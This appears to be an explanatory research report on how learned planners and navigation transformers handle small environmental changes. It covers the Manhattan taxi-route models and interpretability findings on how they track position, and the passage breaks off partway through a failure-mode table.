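# Robustness of learned planning and navigation models to small changes in the environment

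## Learned planners, explicit planners and kinds of small change

Planning, in artificial intelligence and robotics, is the task of finding actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. Examples include finding a route through a city and pushing a block into place with a robot arm. For decades, programmers wrote out a map or a set of rules and had a program search it. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to plan, using recorded routes, video or trial and error. These learned planners can score almost perfectly in situations like those in their training data, but some fail when someone closes one street, moves the goal or repaints the background. Distribution shift is the general name for such differences between the situations in a model's training and those in which people use it.

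### States, actions and models

LaValle (2020) gives the simplest formal version of a planning problem in *2.1.1 Problem Formulation*, a page of his planning textbook. The problem consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a transition function, an initial state and a set of goal states. A state is one distinct situation of the world, such as standing at a particular intersection. The transition function f gives the state x' = f(x, u) that follows from applying action u in state x. A plan is a finite sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. A graph can represent the problem, with states as points and actions as arrows.

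LaValle also warns against putting irrelevant information into the state. In his example, a robot planning a route through France should not have to consider which light bulbs are on in China. A programmer can leave out such details by hand, but a network that builds its own states from camera images has to learn to leave them out, and it may fail to.

Most learned planners work in a looser setting called a Markov decision process, in which transitions may be random and a reward function assigns a number to each state or action. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, lists among the usual assumptions of this setting that the transition and reward functions never change. Many of the changes relevant to this report break that assumption.

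A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on what the agent observes. A world model is an internal representation of an environment's states and of how actions lead from one state to another. In *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for testing world models, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) stress that a world model is not itself a policy. It predicts what would happen after an action, and a separate procedure has to use those predictions to choose an action.

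### A map with five intersections

In an example town, five two-way streets, each of length 1, connect intersections A, B, C, D and G: A–B, B–G, A–C, C–D and D–G. The streets form a ring, so a driver at A can reach G in 2 steps via B or in 3 steps via C and D.

An explicit planner, a program that searches a written-out map, can solve this by working backward from the goal. G is at distance 0, its neighbors B and D are at 1, and A and C are at 2. The driver keeps moving to a neighbor with a smaller distance, which gives the route A-B-G.

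If B–G closes, someone deletes its entry from the list of streets and runs the same search again. D is still at distance 1 from G and C at 2, but A is now at 3, and B, which has become a dead end, is at 4. The route is now A-C-D-G. The search procedure has not changed, and it finds the shortest route as long as the map is right.

Only two of the five distances changed, so a planner can save work by reusing the others. Koenig and Likhachev (2002) designed D* Lite, a search algorithm for a robot crossing unknown terrain. The robot assumes that every unseen cell is passable until it finds otherwise. When it meets a blocked cell, the algorithm updates the cost of the affected moves and recalculates only the distances that have changed and are relevant to the route. Replanning from scratch could take minutes on large terrains. An older algorithm with the same navigation strategy had already cut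 that time by a factor of ten to a hundred, and engineers had used it extensively on real robots. The failures of learned planners are striking partly because explicit planners could already handle blocked passages fairly well more than twenty years ago.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the explicit planner receives information about the closure in exactly the form it needs. If it receives this information only when the car is at B, the trip becomes A-B-A-C-D-G, which takes 5 steps instead of 3. If nobody edits the map, the program keeps returning A-B-G. Somebody also has to make the map in the first place. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe the appeal of instead training a network on turn-by-turn records of trips, which might produce both a map and a routing program without a street survey.

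### Three ways to learn to plan

Vafa and colleagues describe an approach that uses a sequence model, a network that learns to predict the next item in a string, much as a language model predicts the next word. Here the strings are routes. The simplest version would be a pure memorizer, a table that lists one route for every pair of intersections. Every route in it would be correct on the original toy map, but after street B–G closed, the table would still give "B, then G" as the route from A to G. Because the table stores routes rather than streets, deleting a single entry would not fix this. B–G appears in the stored routes for three of the ten pairs (A and G, B and G, B and D), and each needs its own correction.

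A real sequence model may be less crude than this and piece together something like a map from many overlapping routes. Vafa and colleagues tested how far this happens in a transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes. People can also rely on memorized routes. According to the 2025 dissertation, a commuter whose usual route is disrupted by construction is likely to adjust in a highly random and inefficient way if they have never tried another route or cannot tell the disrupted stretch from the unaffected ones.

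Another design learns the dynamics and plans by searching at run time. Maes and colleagues describe an encoder, which turns an observation such as a camera image into a latent state (a compressed list of numbers), and a predictor, which takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. A search program runs many candidate action sequences through the predictor, scores how near each one ends to the goal, and refines the better ones. The agent carries out the first action or first few, makes a new observation, and repeats the search. Engineers call this model predictive control.

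This works like the explicit planner with a network in place of the map, and for some changes the two behave alike. If the car ends up at C, the next search starts from C. But if B–G closes and the predictor has not been updated, the search still returns A-B-G, because that is the shortest route in the outdated model. The problem is not limited to closed streets. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that a search looks for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, so it systematically lands on the model's over-optimistic errors. Nothing marks which of the network's weights encode B–G, so correcting the model normally takes new data and more training.

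The remaining design uses no search. Engineers train a policy by reward (reinforcement learning) or by copying an expert's actions (behavioral cloning), and the trained network maps each observation directly to an action. For trips to G, a perfect policy on the toy map has four entries: at A go to B, at B go to G, at C go to D, and at D go to G. An unexpected arrival at C requires no calculation because the policy already has an entry for it. After the closure, the entries for A and B are wrong, and the policy contains no record of why they used to be right.

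*World Action Planner* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to prefer search over imitation when many tasks share the same dynamics but have different rewards. A transition that the agent has explored helps it plan for every task, while an expert's action helps with only one, so K demonstrations spread over N tasks leave about K/N for each. The searching planner also works out the best action when it needs it, whereas a policy must have the answer stored. This is a good argument for search when the goals are new, but it doesn't apply to the closed street, where the shared dynamics have changed.

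Real systems can combine learned and explicit planning. Dreamer, a family of agents, learns a world model and trains a policy on trajectories imagined inside it, but uses only the policy to act once deployed. MuZero, a game-playing program, uses a learned policy to propose moves and a search to refine them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* sorts systems by whether they plan in the background during training or at the moment of decision. For robustness, this timing matters more than whether the system has a world model, because an agent that planned in the background can have a corrected world model and still act as it did before the correction, until someone retrains its policy.

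### Five kinds of change

Small changes in an environment can affect different parts of the formal problem. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses a version of the Markov decision process with separate functions for transitions, rewards and what the agent observes in a given state. Only the transitions vary in that work, through properties such as gravity and friction, but the same separation gives a way to classify other changes.

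| Change | What moves | Example on the toy map | Correct plan from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced detour | Only the current state | The planner picks B; someone diverts the car to C | Continue C-D-G; the map and the best move at each intersection stay the same |
| Structural change | Transitions: which states connect | B–G closes | A-C-D-G |
| Local change of reward | Rewards | The delivery moves from G to D | A-C-D |
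| Appearance change | Observations | The street signs get a new color | Still A-B-G |
| Change in physical dynamics | Transitions: how far, fast or reliably actions work | Ice slows traffic on A–B | A-B-G, unless the ice adds more than 1 to the trip |

A good score on one kind of change is weak evidence about another, because different changes can call for different responses. When only appearance changes, the planner should carry on as before, but after a structural change that may be a mistake. A planner that ignored everything it saw after setting off would pass any test made up of new colors, but would drive straight at a closed street.

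A structural change can also make a task easier. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) classify changes by their effect on the best solution. Their grid-world test bed, *NovGrid*, alters the rules partway through training. A barrier makes the best solution longer, as when a door that took one key now takes two, and a shortcut makes it shorter. A "delta" change keeps the length the same but requires a different solution, such as using another key. Shortcuts are easy to miss because the old plan still works. Balloch and colleagues note that an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching a key for a door that is no longer locked. Its success rate stays perfect, so the problem shows up only in the length of its route.

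These kinds of change sometimes overlap. In one NovGrid change, an object's color determines whether the agent can interact with it, so color becomes part of the task's rules. A bigger block in a pushing task looks different and also makes contact differently. Before calling something an appearance change, an experimenter has to check whether it also affects how the task works.

Physical changes can affect the commands in a plan and sometimes the path as well. Another NovGrid change makes each "forward" command move the agent two squares instead of one. The best path across the grid may stay the same, but the old commands now make the agent overshoot the turn. When moves become unreliable, the path may also have to change, because a route along the edge of a hazard is safe only if the agent never slips.

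### What counts as small

Closing B–G removes one street in five and breaks three of the ten shortest routes. Closing any other street on the ring would break just as many, because the streets are all equally important. Once B–G is closed, the town is a single line, B-A-C-D-G, and the streets are no longer equal. A–B now carries four of the ten shortest routes and A–C carries six. Closing A–C as well would cut the town in two. Graph theorists measure this importance by betweenness, the number of shortest paths that run through a point or street. An edit that changes a tiny share of the map can affect a large share of the trips, so a test result means little unless we know which share the experimenters kept small.

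Frequency causes a similar confusion. Suppose that at each step of a trip there is a chance p of some change, such as a forced detour, independently of the other steps. A step passes without a change with probability 1 − p, and all L steps do so with probability (1 − p)^L. The chance of at least one change on the trip is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^L.

When p is small and the trip is short, this is close to p times L. For the two-step trip from A to G, p = 1% gives about 2%. City trips are longer. The shortest-path training data of Vafa and colleagues contain 120 million tokens in 2.9 million routes, or about 41 tokens per route. Three of those mark the origin, the destination and the end, which leaves about 38 moves. Over that many moves, a 1% chance of a detour at each step gives a 32% chance of at least one detour per trip, and a 10% chance at each step gives 98%.

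The formula measures disturbances, which don't always cause failure. If a planner recovers from each detour with probability r, it completes the trip with probability (1 − p(1 − r))^L, if nothing else goes wrong. With a 1% chance of a detour at each of 38 steps, a planner that never recovers completes 68% of its trips, and one that recovers from 90% of detours completes 96%. The second figure is slightly too high because detours usually lengthen the trip, which raises L.

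The same arithmetic applies to a learned dynamics model's own mistakes, except that these errors are not independent and they compound. Each prediction is the input to the next, so one bad step moves the imagined state away from anything in the training data, where the next prediction is likely to be even worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reports that the error grows faster than linearly with the number of steps. Engineers respond mainly by keeping imagined trajectories short and replanning often from fresh observations.

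## A transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes and what detours do to it

The Manhattan experiment by Vafa and colleagues is an unusually clean test of forced detours because the true street map is available. Every turn a model outputs can be checked against the map, and an ordinary search program can find the right continuation from any intersection. A failure after a detour therefore can't be attributed to ambiguity in the task.

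### The map, the routes and the models

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each stretch between neighboring intersections as one street. The median intersection has two legal exits. A route is a string of tokens: the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions such as N or SW, and a marker for the end of the trip. No token names the intersections along the way, so a model has to work out its position from the origin and the directions so far.

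New York's taxi records for early 2014 give only where each ride started and ended, so Vafa and colleagues generated the turns themselves in three ways. For the "shortest paths" set, they computed the shortest route for each ride. For "noisy shortest paths", they first added random delays to the streets to simulate traffic, using 50 different patterns of delay, so one ride could have several routes. For "random walks", they ignored the rides and instead picked a random intersection and a length between 3 and 100, then took random legal turns until they reached that length.

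They trained a small and a large GPT-2-style transformer from scratch on each set and analyzed the better of the two.

| Training set | Routes | Tokens | Tokens per route | Model parameters | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 41 | 89 million | Until overfitting |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 55 | 1.5 billion | 5 |
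| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 52 | 1.5 billion | 1 |

### Good scores on the usual tests

For origin-destination pairs absent from the training data, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, meaning that every turn was legal and the trip ended at the destination. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. To complete 99% of 38-move trips, a model can make only about one bad move in 3,800.

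Vafa and colleagues applied two tests that earlier researchers had used to look for world models. The next-token test checks whether the model's top-ranked next move is legal. All three models scored 100% after rounding. The current-state probe is a linear classifier that predicts the current intersection from the model's last-layer activations. Its accuracy was 91% for the shortest-path model, 92% for the noisy-path model and 99% for the random-walk model, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

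Anyone who stopped here would probably conclude that all three models had learned the map.

### Why legal next moves prove little

The next-token test is weak because very different situations can have the same legal next moves. If routes around the previous section's ring of five intersections (A, B, G, D, C in clockwise order) record only the turns "clockwise" and "counterclockwise", both turns are legal at every intersection. A model that doesn't track its position could output either one and score perfectly, at least until it had to predict the end of the route.

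Telling two positions apart requires looking further ahead. If the destination is G, then "clockwise, clockwise, end" is legal from A, because two clockwise moves lead to G. From C, the same moves lead to B, where ending the trip is illegal. Every shorter string is either legal from both A and C or illegal from both.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, makes this idea general. It concerns deterministic finite automata, which are systems with a finite number of states in which each token leads from one state to exactly one next state, or to rejection if the token is illegal. Two strings count as equivalent if every continuation that is legal after one is also legal after the other. According to the theorem, the smallest automaton for a set of rules has exactly one state for each class of equivalent strings. Two consequences follow:

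- Strings that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations.
- Strings that lead to different states must differ on at least one continuation, although it may be a long one.

In the Manhattan task, each state consists of the current intersection and the destination. There are about 21 million such states, plus one for a finished trip. Vafa and colleagues call the continuations that are legal from both of two states the "interior" of that pair. The "boundary" contains the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not the other. On the ring, "clockwise, clockwise" is in the interior of A and C, while "clockwise, clockwise, end" is in the boundary. A test that covers only the next token can therefore miss the boundary entirely.

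Their most striking example is a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Players drop disks into seven columns of n rows each, and the game continues until the board is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. When n is 1,000, a "model" that ignores the board and picks each column with probability 1/7 makes a legal move in more than 99% of all states, though it has no information about the game. For one pair of boards they show, the shortest continuation that separates the two has 4 moves, while about 8.8 × 10^27 continuations of 29 moves fail to separate them.

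Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model which is exactly right about which next tokens are legal, after every possible string, has recovered all the rules. The next-token test is therefore sound in principle, but a model that scores 99.9% on it can still be very far from recovering the rules.

### Compression and distinction

The theorem's two consequences each give a metric. Both metrics need a rule for when a model "accepts" a continuation, because a neural network gives every token a nonzero probability. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model assigns each of its tokens a probability above 0.01.

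Sequence compression tests whether a model treats two routes to the same state alike. On the ring, a driver starting from A can reach B by "clockwise, clockwise, counterclockwise" or by "counterclockwise, clockwise, clockwise". If both trips have the same final destination, any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other. In Manhattan, the experimenters picked a state and two routes of equal length that led to it, sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after one route, and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. The pair failed if the model rejected any token.

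Sequence distinction tests whether a model separates routes that lead to different states, and it is measured by recall and precision. Recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model accepts after one route but not the other. Among the continuations by which the model separates the two routes, precision is the share that are legal from only one state. The random player of cumulative Connect-4 has a recall of 0 because it treats all boards the same.

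| Model | Next-token test | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

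The models performed almost identically on the older tests but differ on the new ones. Both models trained on efficient routes do badly on all the new tests. The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly, but half the time it fails to treat two routes to the same state alike.

A compression score of 0.50 seems less bad than it sounds. If each of the 30 continuations had 40 tokens, a pair would have to pass 1,200 checks, and a model with an independent 1 in 1,700 chance of failing each check would fail about half the pairs.

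 The real checks are not independent, so this is only an illustration of how strict the metric is.

The scores also depend on the threshold. At 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the random-walk model scores 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on distinction recall. At 0.000001, its compression score rises to 0.99, but recall falls to 0.11 because the model then accepts nearly everything. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold. This is convincing for the two models trained on efficient routes, whose distinction scores stay below 0.5 throughout, but for the random-walk model the conclusion depends more on which threshold is used.

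### Redrawing the map from the model's routes

To make the incoherence visible, Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that each model's routes implied. They sampled 6,400 origin-destination pairs and had the model generate a route for each. An algorithm then followed every route on a map that began with the real intersections and no streets, adding a real street whenever one fitted the next direction. When none did, it added an invented one, choosing the endpoint that let the rest of the route continue for as long as possible. To keep the map readable, they allowed one exit per compass direction at each intersection, capped the number of exits, and set a maximum street length of half a mile or a mile.

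This procedure favors the model because it adds a street only when the real ones don't fit. The maps were still tangled, with some streets labeled northwest but running east and others that would need flyovers. Under the tightest limits, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes.

The experimenters built a control to test whether a model with a perfect map could produce such a tangle by making occasional errors. They took routes from the true map and corrupted 20% of them by changing a direction at random, which matched the share of the random-walk model's routes that were invalid. The map drawn from these corrupted routes looked much closer to the real Manhattan.

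The control rules out random errors but not systematic ones. For example, a model might have the right streets but sometimes lose track of where it is on them. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) later found evidence for this explanation inside the random-walk model. The sampled trips were also harder than the training data, and the share of valid routes fell from more than 95% to between 65% and 80%. False streets still appeared when the experimenters returned to origin-destination pairs like those in training, with 50,000 routes.

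### Detours at every step

The detour test uses the same models and map. Given an origin and a destination, the model generates a route one move at a time. At each step, with probability p, the experimenters replace its move. The replacement is a randomly chosen legal move in a "random" detour and the legal move the model ranks lowest in an "adversarial" detour. The replacement becomes part of the route, so the model has the information it needs to work out its new position.

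The table gives the share of trips that remained valid.

| Model | Type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
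| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

A program with the true map would score 1.00 everywhere, because the experimenters allowed only detours that left the destination reachable within the length limit of 100.

With detours at one step in ten, the random-walk model completes essentially all its trips, while the other two models fail on more than nine in ten. Even when the experimenters replace half of its moves with the ones it rates least likely, it reaches the destination 93% of the time.

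Small differences in the table mean little because standard errors run up to 0.05, which suggests about 100 trips per entry. Beckmann and colleagues reran the harshest setting, adversarial detours at 75%, with the original benchmark code and got success rates of 0.0% for the shortest-path model, 0.2% for the noisy-path model and 63.1% for the random-walk model. The random-walk result is somewhat above the published 51%, but the contrast between the models is the same.

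### One percent of moves, not one percent of streets

In MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa describes accuracy falling from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent "if we close just 1 percent of the possible streets". The published table reports a different experiment, in which the street map stays the same and the experimenters replace the model's move with a 1% probability at each step.

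The 67 percent figure probably comes from the first version of the paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit* (2024), which gives 0.67 for the shortest-path model with random detours at 1%. The final version gives 0.69. The article also reports that detours made all the navigation models fail, but the random-walk model scored nearly perfectly with detours at 1% and 10%.

The two kinds of change are easy to confuse because they would disturb about the same number of trips. Closing 1% of the streets at random would remove 98 streets, and a 38-street route would have about a 32% chance of including at least one of them. The same route would also have about a 32% chance of meeting a forced detour if the chance at each step were 1%.

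A model with a perfect but outdated map could score 67% after street closures. Vafa and colleagues forced detours instead, and the same score after detours is much stronger evidence that something is wrong with the model's map or how the model uses it.

### Estimating how often the models recover

The compounding formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how a model that never recovered from a detour would perform. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, it would complete just under 68% of 38-move trips, after allowing for the shortest-path model's 1% failure rate without detours. The published scores are 69% for random detours and 66% for adversarial ones, so the model seems to rarely recover from even one detour.

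This estimate is quite uncertain. With a standard error of 0.05, a score of 69% alone is compatible with a model that recovers from as many as 40% of detours. The adversarial score, and the scores of 67% and 63% in the first version of the paper, make a rate that high less likely.

With a 10% chance of a detour at each move, the same calculation predicts that the model completes fewer than 2% of trips, but the observed figures are 8% and 6%. The gap may arise because trips vary in length and short ones have a fair chance of avoiding detours altogether, even if the model recovers no more often. If half the trips had 20 moves and half had 56, the average would still be 38, but a model that never recovered would complete about 69% of trips at a 1% detour rate and 6% at 10%. These lengths are invented, but the resulting rates fit the published scores well.

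The noisy-path model allows a second check. Its training routes average about 52 moves, so if its test trips are similar and it never recovers from a detour, it should complete about 57% of them at a 1% detour rate. The published scores are 52% and 64%, one below that estimate and one above it.

Vafa and colleagues describe a random detour as a randomly chosen legal move, but don't specify whether it can be the move the model had already picked. If it can, half of the "detours" at an intersection with two exits change nothing. The real detour rate would then be closer to 0.5% than to 1%, and only about 17% of trips would meet a detour, too few to explain a loss of 30 percentage points. Adversarial detours largely avoid this problem, because the model's lowest-ranked legal move is the same as its choice only where there is a single exit, so their scores are a safer basis for the estimate.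 The two kinds of detour have nearly the same effect on the shortest-path model, which suggests that most random replacements did change the move.

The same arithmetic gives almost the opposite result for the random-walk model, which completed 51% of its trips with adversarial detours at 75%. If those trips had only 38 moves, at most about 2 in 100 forced moves could have made a trip fail. Trips with so many detours are surely longer than that, which would make the share even lower.

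### Why aimless routes make a more robust model

The obvious explanation is that the shortest-path data contain only one route for each pair of origin and destination. On the ring, the only training example for a trip from A to G would be "clockwise, clockwise, end". A driver diverted from A to C has started the trip with a counterclockwise move, which no trip from A to G in the data does. The data do contain trips from C to G, which a model could use if it had pieced together a map, but not if it had only learned how trips from A to G continue.

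The random-walk model was trained on routes that contain wrong turns of every kind and the moves that follow them, so a forced detour is hardly a distribution shift for it, at least while detours are rare.

Scale is unlikely to explain the difference, even though the random-walk model is 17 times as large as the shortest-path model and its training set has 39 times as many tokens. The noisy-path model has the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk model, yet it is just as fragile as the shortest-path model. It also processed more tokens in training, about 8.4 billion over five passes through its data, against 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. Its data contain fewer distinct routes, so the comparison isn't perfect, but variety of situations seems to matter far more than size. Fifty patterns of traffic evidently didn't provide enough variety, presumably because every route was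 still efficient.

The random-walk model can handle almost any detour, but its directions are inefficient because the routes it was trained on wander. On trips between intersections 10 to 25 moves apart, Beckmann and colleagues found that its successful routes were on average 3.7 times as long as the shortest ones. The shortest-path model gives excellent directions as long as the driver never makes a mistake. Vafa and colleagues did not train a model on efficient routes that start from wrong turns, which would be the natural way to look for both robustness and efficiency.

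### The same contrast in Othello, and later training methods

The same pattern appears in the board game Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing transformers that predict Othello moves, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games made of random legal moves. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. Both always produced valid games when none of their moves were replaced. With random replacements for 1% of moves, the championship model's share of valid games fell to 66%, and with 10% it fell to 5%. The synthetic model stayed at 97% or higher even when half the moves were replaced. Champions avoid bad moves, so a model trained only on their games has few examples of the positions that bad moves lead to.

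Large language models had similar trouble with compression on a simple seating puzzle. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

Some of the random-walk model's remaining weakness came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the same random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance had not leveled off after the first. With random detours at 75%, an ordinary next-token model completed 85% of its trips, up from 74% in the original study. A model trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token completed 95%. This added objective pushes the model to summarize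 its current position instead of looking back over the whole route. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, also report that a model is more robust on the Manhattan task when it learns to predict several tokens ahead and those predictions are tied to its later internal states.

These newer results also make the link between the metrics and robustness less clear. Vafa and colleagues found that the model with the best scores also handled detours best, which they took as support for their metrics, but they compared only three models. Teoh and colleagues trained one model with a different multi-token method, JTP. Its compression score was 0.32, about half the ordinary model's 0.65, yet it completed 87% of its trips with detours, slightly more than the ordinary model did.

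## What the taxi model holds inside, and why it still goes wrong

A model can make an illegal turn because its street map is wrong, or because it has lost track of its position on a correct map. Vafa and colleagues probed for the model's position but otherwise tested only its outputs, which can look the same in both cases. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues published an analysis of the random-walk model's activations. They found a nearly complete map and traced most of the illegal turns to the model losing track of its position.

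### Reading a position from the activations

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token. In this model the list has 1,600 numbers, and each of the 48 layers reads the list and adds to its values. Researchers call this list the residual stream. They often treat a piece of information in it, such as "the taxi is at X", as a direction in 1,600-dimensional space, called a feature.

Beckmann and colleagues computed one feature for each intersection. They averaged the residual stream over every time a training ride passed through that intersection, then subtracted the average over all positions. To decode the position on a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the current residual stream. At layer 18 this was right 99.7% of the time, and 99.6% of intersections were decoded correctly on at least nine visits in ten.

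Decoding information from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) gives an example from sequence models of a board game. Probes could read the board from the activations, but the activation changes that would alter a probe's output were almost perpendicular to those that would alter the model's next move.

### Moving the taxi by editing its activations

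Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the model uses its location features by "teleporting" the taxi. On the ring of five intersections from the earlier sections, a taxi at B reaches G by going clockwise, and a taxi at D by going counterclockwise. Teleporting the taxi from B to D would mean subtracting the feature for B, adding the feature for D, and checking whether the model now outputs "counterclockwise".

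In Manhattan, they made this edit once, at layer 11. The model then chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used the features of random intersections. Over a larger set of 24,877 scenes, 99.3% of the testable intersections passed at least once and 94.0% passed in more than half of their scenes. The second figure is more informative because an intersection can pass once by luck. Directions taken from a linear probe worked at most 59% of the time, although the probe decoded positions almost as well as the averages did.

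All of these scenes are one move from the destination and near the start of a ride. The test shows that the position features drive the next move under easy conditions.

### Streets and the direction of the goal

A map must include streets as well as intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues fed each intersection's average state at layer 31 directly into the model's output stage, the output stage gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. This doesn't show whether the model represents where each street leads, so they ran two further tests.

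- They injected an intersection's feature into a neutral prompt, added a move, and measured which feature grew most. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.
- They trained a linear readout for each move to predict the next intersection from the residual stream. It was right 89.2% of the time for intersections left out of its training, against 0.03% when they shuffled the answers.

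An explicit planner with one street in ten wrong would plan poorly, but these tests probably understate what the model has learned. In a smaller model, the injection test score fell from 59% to 32% late in training while the linear readout kept improving, so a low score on that test is weak evidence that streets are missing.

The model also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in the residual stream where the angle gives the destination's direction with a median error of 18°. When they set this angle by hand, the taxi traveled in roughly the chosen direction for the next 12 moves. When they removed the plane, more than 99% of moves stayed legal, but the taxi reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away on only 23% of rides, down from 94%. This looks more like following legal streets in the direction of the destination than calculating distances backward from it, as the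 explicit planner does.

Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders. Adjusting it cut the average successful route from 3.7 to 1.3 times the shortest possible length, but the share of trips that ended at the destination fell from 95% to 89%. The model can therefore find much shorter routes than the ones described in the previous section, and those long routes seem to be mostly a pattern learned from the training data.

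### How a good map produces an illegal turn

The model keeps a running estimate of its position instead of recalculating it from the origin. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the position information stored at earlier tokens cut decoding accuracy from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the last six positions restored accuracy to 91.7%. Erasing the earlier moves instead had almost no effect.

This estimate is vulnerable because the model stores more features than it has independent directions, which is called superposition. The model has 4,516 intersection features, but 244 dimensions hold 90% of their variance, so many features have to overlap. The average angle between a feature and its nearest neighbor is 48°, where 90° would mean no overlap.

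A short calculation shows what the overlap does. Let w be the strength of the position signal, meaning the component of the residual stream along the true intersection's feature. Let r be everything else. A wrong intersection whose feature has direction u, at angle θ to the true one, is then active with strength w cos θ + r·u. It overtakes the true intersection when

r·u > w(1 − cos θ).

In the typical slip from which the model recovers, w is 360 and cos θ is 0.65, so the wrong feature needs a push of 126 from the rest of the activity. The noise, which is the usual size of such a push, is 56. A nearly unrelated feature, with cos θ = 0.08, would need a push of 331, about six times the noise, which should almost never happen. If w drops to 171, the same feature needs only 157, less than three times the noise. With more than 4,500 candidates, one of them is quite likely to get a push that large.

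The position signal normally gets stronger as a ride goes on and weaker with distance from the destination. Noise also grows with the number of moves. The signal drops sharply when a ride is both late and far from its destination, which Beckmann and colleagues define as at least 60 moves taken and at least 20 still to go. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides meet both conditions. In the test that Vafa and colleagues used to redraw the map, destinations were typically 32 moves away instead of 9, and the share rose to 5.4%. Those positions account for 57% of the illegal moves.

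Part of the weakening seems to be learned. Replacing only the destination token with one for a more distant destination weakened the signal in 87% of cases. Beckmann and colleagues don't know what purpose this serves.

Once a wrong intersection is the most active, the model favors moves that are legal there, some of which may be illegal at the taxi's actual position. Beckmann and colleagues deliberately produced this failure by weakening the signal and adding noise at points where the model had the correct position.

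### Why most slips do no harm

Most slips don't lead to an illegal turn, because the features that are easiest to confuse tend to belong to intersections with the same legal moves. Grouping Manhattan's intersections by their legal moves gives 104 groups, and for 91% of intersections, the feature is closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, where an affordance is what a situation allows an agent to do. In the typical slip from which the model recovers, every move that is legal at the wrong intersection is also legal at the true one. All five intersections on the toy ring allow the same two turns, so a slip there could never cause an illegal turn.

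The model has time to recover from a harmless position error because its next estimate draws on several earlier positions. In the redrawn-map test, a wrong intersection was the most active at 1.5% of steps, and the model's estimate was correct again within five moves in 68% of those cases.

Vafa and three co-authors had earlier treated the same kind of grouping as a weakness. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), they found that models applied to new tasks tend to treat different Othello boards alike if the boards allow the same next moves. These models often recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this bias to the part of the training signal that comes directly from predicting the next token.

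Both views fit what Beckmann and colleagues found as they trained a smaller taxi model. After 1,500 of 300,000 training steps, the model had the full set of legal moves right for 87% of intersections, but only 9% of intersections were well decoded. By the end, both figures were about 99%, and most of the grouping by legal moves remained. Once a model can also tell the intersections apart, this grouping is useful protection rather than a serious limitation.

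### Four kinds of failure

Beckmann and colleagues sorted the illegal moves by the model's activations just before each one. The table gives the share of illegal moves in each category for the redrawn-map test and for the detour and compression tests.

| Failure | State of the activations | Redrawn map | Detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | A wrong intersection that shares few legal moves is most active | 25% | 33% | 25% |
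| Silent slip | The true intersection is most active, but others active alongside it promote an illegal move | 24% | 9% | 22% |
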